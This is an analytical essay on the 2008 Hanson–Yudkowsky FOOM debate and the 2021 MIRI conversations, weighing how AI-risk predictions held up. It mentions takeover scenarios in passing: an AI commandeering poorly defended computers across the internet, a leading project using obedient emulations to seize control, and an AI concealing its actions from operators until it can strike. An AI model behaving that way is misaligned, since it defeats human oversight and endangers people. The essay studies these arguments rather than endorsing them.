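# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the 2021 MIRI conversations as records for checking how AI risk arguments changed

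## What a dated debate can show about a later change of argument

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the 2021 MIRI conversations are two published records of disagreement about advanced AI. The first began on a blog in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could improve its own system so fast that it outgrew everyone else within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky called such an event "FOOM". The second is a set of chat logs from late 2021. In them Yudkowsky and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit he works for, argued with outside researchers about how suddenly artificial general intelligence would arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do roughly the range of intellectual work that humans do.)

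People still go back to both exchanges because they took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, turned out to give sensible answers to moral questions and mostly to do what their users meant. Critics said that MIRI's case for expecting disaster had led readers to expect something else, and that MIRI's writers then changed the case to fit. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) summarized the reply he kept hearing from MIRI, which was that it had never worried that an AI would fail to understand human values, only that the AI would not care about them. Two years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the complaint general in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that whenever evidence turns up against Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, the two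 answer that their theories were compatible with it all along. Barnett and his co-authors considered the result the same whether the two were reinterpreting old claims or the old claims had been too vague to exclude anything.

The two possibilities are quite different for anyone checking the complaint, and there is a third, that Yudkowsky and Soares really did say it at the time. Old texts can often show which of the three is true. Barnett himself thinks MIRI's present arguments matter far more than its old ones, and that seems right for deciding whether AI is dangerous. But readers who can't judge the present arguments directly have to decide how far to trust the people making them, and the old arguments matter for that decision.

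### Ad hoc revision and refinement

A theory seldom yields a prediction by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* uses Newton as the example. An astronomer can't predict tonight's sky from the laws of motion and gravitation without adding assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, about which bodies are out there, how heavy they are and how they are moving. If a planet then turns up in the wrong place, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which, so the astronomer may keep Newton's laws and suppose that an unseen body is pulling on the planet. AI risk arguments work the same way. "A sufficiently capable AI with slightly wrong goals would do enormous harm" implies nothing about a chatbot in 2023 until someone specifies how capable is sufficient, and if the chatbot behaves well, a believer can keep the theory and raise the threshold.

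Karl Popper's rule for such rescues, as quoted in Critical Rationalism's *Stanford Encylopedia Criticisms* (2010), was to accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. The unseen body passes because astronomers can look for it. Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, judged whole series of revisions by whether they led to surprising new predictions, some of which came true. Newton's followers could point to Halley's comet, which returned seventy-two years later where Halley had calculated it would. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, had only explanations invented after each failure. A change is an ad hoc revision if it only accommodates a failed prediction, and a refinement if it explains the failure and also yields new predictions that could fail. A refinement can still be false. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers found no unseen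 body to account for it, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's, though Lakatos thought the astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime.

### What the date adds

This test requires knowing what a theory's supporters predicted before the evidence came in. A dated record lets readers check this without relying on memory, which is a poor guide. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the 2008 predictions, concludes from some 700 pages of reading that the positions people remember from the debate differ somewhat from those in the text. A reviewer of Barnett's 2023 post, then in their forties, found it hard to recall major changes of mind from the previous two decades and suspected that this was common.

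A later position may be stated in such a record, left open by it, or contradicted by it. Suppose that in 2015 an economist publishes an article warning that a new bridge will put the local ferry out of business. Five years after the bridge opens, the ferry is making good money from tourists, and the economist explains that the warning was only about commuters. If the economist wrote in 2015 that tourists would keep taking the ferry, the later position was *stated*. If the economist wrote only of "passengers", without distinguishing between kinds, it was *left open*. If the economist wrote that even tourists would drive across, the record *contradicts* it.

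An economist who has watched the ferry prosper should contradict their earlier view, so the only fault in the third case is the words "only ever". The second case is harder to judge, because the 2015 text fits both an honest clarification and a convenient one. The distinction between refinement and ad hoc revision helps here. If the economist goes on to predict that the ferry will drop its early-morning sailings within two years, readers can check the prediction, whereas simply making tourists an exception gives them nothing to check.

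### What an opponent is good for

An opponent in a debate will challenge an undefined term that an essay's readers might tolerate. On 16 November 2008 Hanson posted a list of factors that decide how far the winner in a field pulls ahead of its rivals. He described the worrying outcome as an "unfriendly" innovation, meaning one that let a single competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he used the word to describe what an AI ultimately values and does, so a dominant AI could still be friendly. Hanson reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects the exchange, therefore contains a dated statement of what the two agreed on, which neither would have had much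 reason to write alone.

The 2021 logs have similar moments. Richard Ngo, one of the outside researchers, asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that his model rules out very little. He thought people with enough knowledge could build almost anything safely, but he expected them to fail because they would have to get dangerous things right on the first try. This answer is useful to have on record because it means a harmless AI mathematician would not by itself contradict him. It also gives some support to the complaint that his theory is hard to test. In the second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky begin from Ngo's claim that Yudkowsky's early writings on recursive self-improvement (an AI improving the design of AI, including its own) had the wrong focus.

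Conversation has its own defects as evidence, because people improvise. Yudkowsky began his critique of "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by offering to try ["liveblogging"](#) it. Remarks typed while reading are weaker commitments than claims in a considered article.

Topics also drift. In a note added to the first log, which records a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky admits that he came with things he wanted to explain while Ngo came with questions, so he can look evasive, and some answers come much later than the questions.

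The same note asks readers to report what Eliezer replied to whom, rather than call something "Eliezer's main idea". He says that he argues about whatever the other person doubts, and that this has changed over the years. If so, a new emphasis need not be a new belief, and a point's absence from a log is weak evidence that someone had rejected it or never thought of it. This explanation is convenient for him, but readers can search the older texts, and a point that appears nowhere in them counts as left open, even if its author later finds it obvious.

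The worst gap is the lack of resolution rules, which are conditions fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Hanson and Yudkowsky set none in 2008, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls the search for clear predictions in the book painful. The 2021 participants did a little better, because Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument led to a bet on whether an AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

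### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened the exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias on 12 November 2008 with a post about an imaginary company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world. He was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and hoped at the time to build a self-improving AI himself. Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky met for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. According to Dai and Crowley's reference page on the forum LessWrong, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala in 2012 to write a summary.

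MIRI, which employed Yudkowsky, published the whole debate in 2013 as a free ebook of 62 chapters and, according to Haggstrom (2013), 730 pages. MIRI's page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* mentions "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations", so the text may differ slightly from what was written in 2008. For example, the chapter dated 16 November contains Hanson's reworded sentence, and the old wording survives only because Yudkowsky quoted it. The chapters also include only a selection of the comments, with links to the original posts.

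A passage's page number helps show when it was written. The live debate starts on page 431, and the last 150 pages or so, from page 562, are a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 with no opponent answering him. Several of the passages that later readers quote on whether algorithms matter more than hardware have page numbers in the 600s, so they were written five years after the blog posts, and a good deal happened in AI in between.

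### The 2021 conversations

The 2021 conversations took place mostly on Discord, a chat platform, in channels that MIRI set up. MIRI's index lists twelve logs of conversations held from 5 September to 27 November 2021. It also lists two essays, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky and a reply by Holden Karnofsky. Soares moderated the conversations that included Ngo. The sequence page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gives the main participants' affiliations: Yudkowsky was at MIRI, Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, and Ngo had by then joined OpenAI. Karnofsky, Beth Barnes, Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's Rob Bensinger also contributed.

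Bensinger writes in *2021 MIRI Conversations* that he edited and posted the logs, with formatting help from Matthew Graves. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, removed some names, and swapped the order of some messages, marking the swaps with extra timestamps. The logs appeared from November 2021 to the end of February 2022. MIRI then announced a public question session with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah, which gave the people on the other side a chance to object to any editing mistakes.

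Most messages in the MIRI conversations are timed to the minute, which is more precise than the dating in the 2008 book, but a log can include material from other dates. The "Takeoff Speeds" log by Christiano and Yudkowsky, from mid-September, includes a comment that Yudkowsky added on 22 November, the day MIRI (2021) posted the log on its blog. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), mixes chat with emails and follow-ups.

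### Which AI systems existed

| Date | Text | Already in existence | Still to come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2008 | Blog posts | Deep Blue, Cyc | Watson, AlexNet |
| June 2011 | Live debate | Watson | AlexNet |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky's technical report; the book | AlexNet | GPT-3 |
| September to November 2021 | Chats | GPT-3, Codex, and by November EfficientZero | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Cyc was a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Watson, also from IBM, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in early 2011. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is the usual starting point for the deep learning boom. In 2008, speech recognisers and translation software used programs that guessed the next word from the previous few, but nobody could hold a conversation with these programs or ask them for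 an essay. The blog posts therefore predate the evidence on modern language models.

The 2021 conversations took place more than a year after GPT-3's release, although people sometimes treat them as if they came before it. OpenAI had also released Codex, a related model that writes computer code, that summer. About half an hour into the first conversation, Yudkowsky cites GPT-3 as evidence that he had been closer to the truth than Hanson in 2008, and Ngo soon offers it as some evidence against Yudkowsky's own view. They return to it on 4 October, when Ngo asks how much it favours Christiano. By 3 November Christiano and Yudkowsky are arguing over EfficientZero, a new system that had learned to play Atari games.

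The logs can therefore show what these people thought before ChatGPT and GPT-4, the model on which Barnett based his 2023 argument, but not what anyone thought before GPT-3. One reviewer of Barnett's post held that many people had already changed their minds when GPT-3 appeared. If so, a remark from September 2021 that fits well with language models may already reflect a changed view. Checking this requires an older text, as does checking Yudkowsky's remark about Hanson, which is a claim about the 2008 debate made thirteen years later.

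## 2008 to 2013: what Hanson and Yudkowsky each predicted

Yudkowsky set out his thesis in full on 1 December 2008, nearly three weeks into the exchange. He expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By this he meant that a single AI would improve over "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 235) while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. He thought this AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might develop by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers within seventy-two hours.

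Hanson also expected very fast change. He saw four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another such jump would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled every week to every month, though he put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. He disagreed that the change would be "local". On page 26 he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. In the printed comments Yudkowsky did not dispute this guess and corrected Hanson only on who had invented the idea, which was I. J. Good.

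Yudkowsky gave the fullest description of Hanson's alternative, on pages 275 and 276, and warned that it might be a straw man. In it, a large population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills. No single AI is more competent overall than a human, but the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improve together very quickly, and existing people and companies share in the gains. Three days later, Hanson quoted most of this description without objecting to it and defended the part about sharing.

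### Two ideas of where growth comes from

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a division of labour in history. Evolution designed the human brain, human brains worked out science, and people used science to build bridges. The benefits hardly ever flowed back to the start, because nobody has used physics to redesign their own cortex. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking algorithms would connect the end of this chain to its beginning, and he thought nothing in the record of human progress showed what would happen then.

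Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to show how abrupt the result could be. When each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 further splits, the radiation doubled every two minutes, but at 0.9994 it would have died away. Physicists call this number k, and Yudkowsky asked what k would be for an AI, meaning how many further improvements each improvement leads to.

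Hanson had begun the exchange by casting doubt on loops of this kind, using Douglas Engelbart as his example. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. He had as good a chance as anyone had ever had to start a loop of tools improving tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that such loops are common in economies and usually run out quickly. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's k was below 1 because a mouse does not design better mice. He said the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

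### When self-improvement fizzles, compounds or explodes

A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let A be an AI's ability to improve AI, and suppose that A grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

dA/dt = c·Aᵖ

The constant c sets the initial pace, and the exponent p measures how much current ability helps with further improvement. Each case in the table starts at A = 1 with an initial improvement rate of 10% a year.

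| Exponent | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 2.00 | 10.0 | no value: A becomes infinite at year 10 |

If p is below 1, ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p equals 1, the percentage stays constant, as with compound interest. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite ability at a definite date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so some limit has to slow the growth before then.

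Self-improvement can also stop altogether. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later pass adds a fifth of the previous gain. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets past 25%.

Yudkowsky illustrated an explosion with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power (pages 320 to 323). With human engineers, chips double in speed every eighteen months. He imagined the engineers as software running on their own chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The second takes eighteen months of the engineers' thinking time, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes nine calendar months. The third takes four and a half, and the infinite series would finish within three years. He called the scenario unrealistic and thought it missed the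 interesting part, because these engineers only get faster, while an AI could also become better designed.

Hanson said that if this amounted to adding one more power to the growth equation, it was an open question which AIs would do it. Yudkowsky didn't recognise his idea in that phrase, but it accurately describes the chip example. Ordinary Moore's law makes the rate of improvement proportional to chip speed, and putting the engineers on the chips makes it proportional to the square of chip speed, so the exponent p goes from 1 to 2.

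Yudkowsky argued from evolution that a real AI should have a high p. Natural selection searches blindly and with roughly constant effort, and it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, so brains improved at a steady or rising pace. Human brains then stayed about the same but produced technology at an exponential pace. If that technology were used to improve the brains themselves, he thought, progress should either stall or accelerate explosively, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

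Hanson compared this to a start-up that surveys possible models of demand for its product, finds that sales grow explosively in half of them, and concludes that the company is a good investment. He argued that few million-dollar investments return billions, no matter how many equations allow it. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off in this way, but he argued that no general law forbids it, since a few companies do grow like Google.

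Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky measured p or k in 2008, and Yudkowsky doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff at all. He returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a 93-page technical report that MIRI released on 29 April 2013. Its central question is what returns an AI gets from investing computing power or better algorithms in thinking, and whether it can reinvest them. The online announcement, *New report*, describes the report as a more coherent successor to the debate and the question as whether the process will "die out or blow up". As the next step, Yudkowsky proposed writing these returns down as formal curves, so that each side could state which assumptions the historical record would falsify. This was much closer to what Hanson had been asking for, though Yudkowsky still regarded it as work to be done more than four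 years after the exchange began.

### Whether one project can outrun the rest

In the equation, A could be the ability of one AI in a basement or of the whole world economy, and a high exponent favours a single winner only if projects keep their improvements to themselves. If p = 2, as before, and a rival starts 10% behind the leader, the leader is about twice as capable as the rival after nine years and twelve times as capable shortly before year ten. With p = 1, the gap would stay at 10% of the leader's ability. If the rival can copy the leader's improvements as they appear, their abilities rise together whatever the exponent.

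Hanson focused on whether others could copy an advance. Early humans took over from other apes, he wrote on page 128 of Hanson and Yudkowsky, because better brain genes could not cross into chimpanzees. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, so the pioneers gained much less. He wanted to know which case AI would resemble. Yudkowsky replied that the gains would come from rewritten thinking algorithms, which humans can't install. This explains why people would fall behind the AIs, but not why one AI would leave the other AIs behind, which Hanson immediately asked about.

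Two days after defining FOOM, Yudkowsky listed what his analysis did and did not allow (pages 273 to 276). These are his most checkable commitments in the 2008 posts. He ruled out an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out an AI that its programmers push through human level to slightly above a very smart human, but that still gains no insight into its own workings and keeps improving smoothly with no explosion. He considered it unlikely but allowed that programmers could push an AI smoothly as far as *average* human ability, and said this would count against him "to some degree". He gave no dates or probabilities, and he did not say how anyone would tell whether an AI had insight into its own workings.

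### Seven narrower questions

| Question | Hanson (pages) | Yudkowsky (pages) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes, hedged (225–230); softened by 2011 (496) | No, firm (228–229) |
| AI or brain emulation first? | Emulation, hedged (26) | AI, as Hanson reports it (26) |
| Can AIs exchange learned content? | Yes, as designs converge; firm (339–341) | Only with difficulty; firm, with exceptions (278–280) |
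| Do one project's improvements help others? | Yes, by default (128–129, 300) | No, if designs stay diverse (280–282); softened by 2013 (663) |
| Algorithms or computing power? | Computing power and content (497, from 2011) | Algorithms, firm (601–628, from 2013); the 1996 desktop is a guess (257) |
| Few large insights or many small ones? | Mostly small (10, 144, 231–233) | Large ones can be decisive (141–144) |
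| How much inherited human knowledge? | A great deal, firm (341–342) | Less than a baby has at the start (342) |

#### Cyc and human knowledge

Before creating Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could modify its own problem-solving rules. It won a championship in a space-fleet war game and improved itself for a while, then stalled. Lenat decided that AI programs learn slowly because they know too little, so he started Cyc to give them the knowledge they lacked, typed in by hand. Hanson found this reasonable and admired Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration." Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO had failed because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that spares people from trying every possibility, and that no quantity of typed sentences would supply it.

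Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word inside it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he called the rest of its contents "fake knowledge". Hanson objected that people would fail too, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word they spoke or heard turned into a random one.

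Hanson's support for Cyc in his post "I Heart Cyc" was qualified. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents, but only if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed. He also wrote that Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he allowed by 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. Yudkowsky said in the same year that Cyc's promise had been falsified a little more each year.

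Hanson claimed more broadly that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content". He wrote on page 341 that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design was "pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't a case of raw data going into a good design. Hanson said that babies inherit a great deal about which patterns to look for, and that parents tell them the rest. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with considerably less built in than a baby, and to make up the difference through what its programmers wrote and what it learned as it developed.

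Hanson then explained that by content he meant anything in a system that helps it focus its attention well, including good starting assumptions. This definition makes his claim harder to score, because it could cover part of what Yudkowsky would call a good algorithm. He was clearer when he wrote next that good reasoning rules would not get an AI very far, and that it would need some way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

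#### Sharing between AIs

Yudkowsky took his evidence from the AI research of 2008. Every project had its own design, and nobody could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. He thought even two AIs running the same code would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He allowed that AIs with the same designer could overcome this with a fair amount of work, and that superintelligences could in the long run. He also told Hanson that anyone who expected things to change would have to argue for it.

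Hanson based his forecast on the history of technology. New inventions appear in a confusing variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a few standard designs. He expected AI to do the same once companies were building it for customers, because commercial software shares standards more than research software does. He didn't say what the standard design would be or how learned content would pass between systems.

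Yudkowsky predicted that if AI projects went on having incompatible designs, improvements to the algorithms themselves would "definitely stay put, not spread". He admitted that a major new algorithm might be worth selling, but few algorithms in the field had caught on widely. He argued that even if AIs shared everything, humans would still lose, because nobody can upgrade a brain whose neurons fire at most a hundred times a second. Widespread sharing would therefore count against his prediction of a single runaway AI, but not against his fear that AIs would leave humanity behind.

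He later conceded that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates this concession to the 2011 live debate but cites page 663, which is in the 2013 report.

#### Algorithms, hardware and insight

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast how powerful the supercomputers of 2008 would be and estimated that they could match a human brain. In a comment on a post by Hanson about manufacturing, Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had greatly overestimated the computing power needed. He wrote that someone could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (page 257 of the volume). He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain especially well and that slow neurons must force it to use wasteful methods. He said his estimate was very rough and had no real numbers behind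 it.

Yudkowsky's estimate concerns what is possible for someone who understands intelligence well, so it should not be scored as a forecast that the first human-level AI would run on such a machine. He did think hardware could matter. In one of his scenarios, an AI that is improving too slowly to matter takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra computing power sets off the intelligence explosion. But he thought that ten thousand times the computing power might make such an AI improve only ten times as fast, and he said that AI did not depend on Moore's law continuing. In 2013 he still expected returns on algorithms to dominate, though he could not rule out that a large agency would build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware.

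Hanson said little about hardware in the 2008 posts. He stated his view clearly in 2011, after Watson had won *Jeopardy!*. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously", and that new designs deserve only a small part of the credit (p. 497).

Hanson gave new designs so little credit because he thought useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as key ideas. Engelbart's team had the key ideas, he argued, but would hardly have done better even if they had seen a demonstration of modern software. In 2010 he made the same point about cities. He argued that New York's land is worth trillions because of how the city is organised, yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that outcompetes all the others. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, work by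 getting many details right.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was calculus, a single idea that made many kinds of problems easier. He expected programmers with comparable insights into intelligence to gain a sudden advantage over those without them, and an AI to speed up sharply once it could do AI research itself. Hanson agreed that a few insights have very wide use but thought that most have little. In his list of points on which the two seemed to agree, he had described hand-coded AI as resting on "a few big and lots of little insights". They disagreed about the proportion of big to little insights, which neither specified. Yudkowsky's scenarios also included one in which programmers with no deep understanding build a fast, mediocre mind that then improves itself, so the arrival of AI without a grand theory would not prove him wrong.

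#### Emulations

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Hanson estimated from technology trends that this was two to six decades away. Older AI researchers mostly told him that success with hand-coded AI was many decades off, so he guessed that emulation would come first. He called his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point modest. He also said they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and neither confidently offered a narrower estimate.

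Carl Shulman argued that emulations could also lead to a takeover. In Hanson's scenario, companies would make millions of copies of a trained worker and delete them when the training became obsolete. Shulman wrote that if the owners could make whole populations accept deletion, a leading project could use an equally obedient population to seize control of the world. Hanson replied that poor societies had often accepted early death without becoming totalitarian, and that being able to repossess a worker's hardware was a long way from world government.

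### Which ideas to trust about something new

Both men came to think that their disagreement about AI rested on a disagreement about method. On 3 December 2008, Hanson argued that inventing theories is far too easy, so people should test them on familiar subjects, where evidence is plentiful, and use only ideas that have already worked when they turn to remote ones (Hanson and Yudkowsky, pp. 270–271). His own ideas came from growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data. Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas about optimization (roughly, the power to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones) largely on his own.

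Yudkowsky thought that past patterns could mislead when the thing producing them changed. Moore's law had held for decades, but human engineers had kept it going throughout. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress would surely speed up. The historical data couldn't settle the matter, because they fit a doubling every eighteen months of calendar time and a doubling every eighteen months of engineers' thinking time equally well. The predictions would differ only if engineers started thinking faster, which had never happened.

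Yudkowsky also applied Hanson's standard to Hanson's own work. In a 1998 paper, Hanson had modelled an economy with machine workers, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the model left out workers who think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson said he had used one of the simplest standard growth models, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed into one quantity of labour. After some argument, he accepted that a research sector might reasonably need a different formula, but he never gave the general criterion Yudkowsky had asked for.

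Hanson's complaint was also reasonable. In June 2008 he had tried to get a prediction out of Yudkowsky's theory. He reasoned that if the deepest changes to the process of optimization matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. The fossil and economic records did not fit this prediction well. Yudkowsky answered in November that he was talking about how fast new designs appear, which population and production measure badly. He suggested measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, and he thought biologists could test some of his assumptions in a laboratory. But he brought no such measurements to the debate, so his reply dismissed the existing evidence without offering any other that could count against his theory. He admitted that before he met Hanson, it had never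 occurred to him that his view should yield numerical predictions.

Yudkowsky challenged Hanson's rule by asking which ideas, tested only on the world before humans, could have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence an observer at that time would have had, and that some observers might not have had enough to make a decent prediction.

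## 2021: Christiano and Yudkowsky on how suddenly advanced AI will arrive

Paul Christiano already accepted that AI would one day improve itself extremely quickly, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about the years before that. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world economy by the time anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful one. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. On 14 September 2021 he wrote section-by-section objections to the essay, and Christiano joined him late that evening to argue. That day's discussion, logged in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), led to further conversations that ran until November.

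### The output-doubling test

Christiano's essay gives a test for the speed of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In 2021 Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4% a year, and at 3% a doubling takes about twenty-three years. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years in which the economy grew about six times as fast as usual.

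Christiano's "slow" takeoff could be "moderate" by the standard of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The research group AI Impacts points out that the book reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and calls one that lasts months or years "moderate". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagined an AI that can replace people at any work and whose output triples every year. The table shows this scenario with human output held at 100.

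| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output doubles in the fifth year. It nearly doubles over the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though AI goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling would come before it.

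Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He accepted Christiano's test on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system within days would count as doubling output in a year, and he was then very confident that no four-year doubling would come first. He allowed that ordinary AI might lift growth to 10%, but said this would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. When the two discussed a bet on growth, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended.

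### Crowded fields

Christiano's reasons are mostly economic. If a technology is worth a lot of money, many people work on it, and they use up the easy improvements as they go, so giant leaps are rare. A slightly worse version of a technology is also usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. In the essay, Christiano imagines a project that raises enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and then made "absurd profits" for six months.

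Christiano was willing to test this on one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In a log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky from 20 and 21 September 2021, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, also used in chess. The strongest of AlphaGo's early successors stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so Go programs had made sixteen years of progress in about five. Christiano first put DeepMind five years ahead of schedule, then revised this to about ten. He conceded that this was a big jump and attributed it to how little effort had gone into Go before a large laboratory took it up. Yudkowsky worried that people can always find, in hindsight, a measure that makes a surprise seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from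 2014.

Carl Shulman made the same case in terms of probability. In a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Shulman wrote that when thousands or millions of people contribute, inventions are not so lumpy that the law of large numbers fails. He still expected progress to accelerate wildly, because AI would help improve its own hardware and software. But he thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for a hidden algorithm to make AI leap ahead at the same moment. Yudkowsky's FOOM usually includes both this feedback and the leap, so evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would fit both his forecast and Shulman's.

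Rob Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies bears much on the question. He argued that either there is a compact algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning or there isn't, and the growth of bridges and steamships would look the same either way. Ajeya Cotra answered that the historical cases measure how often someone finds a huge improvement in something many people are already trying hard to improve, and that using them this way doesn't require thinking AI resembles a bridge.

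### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky thought the essay relied throughout on a bad intuition, that a design with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the effect. He asked which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods of determining protein structures. His more worrying example was an AI that could hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect them to catch it, whereas an AI that could hide everything would strike.

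Yudkowsky granted that someone can look back over any history of development and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. For example, he wrote that the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor an hour earlier.

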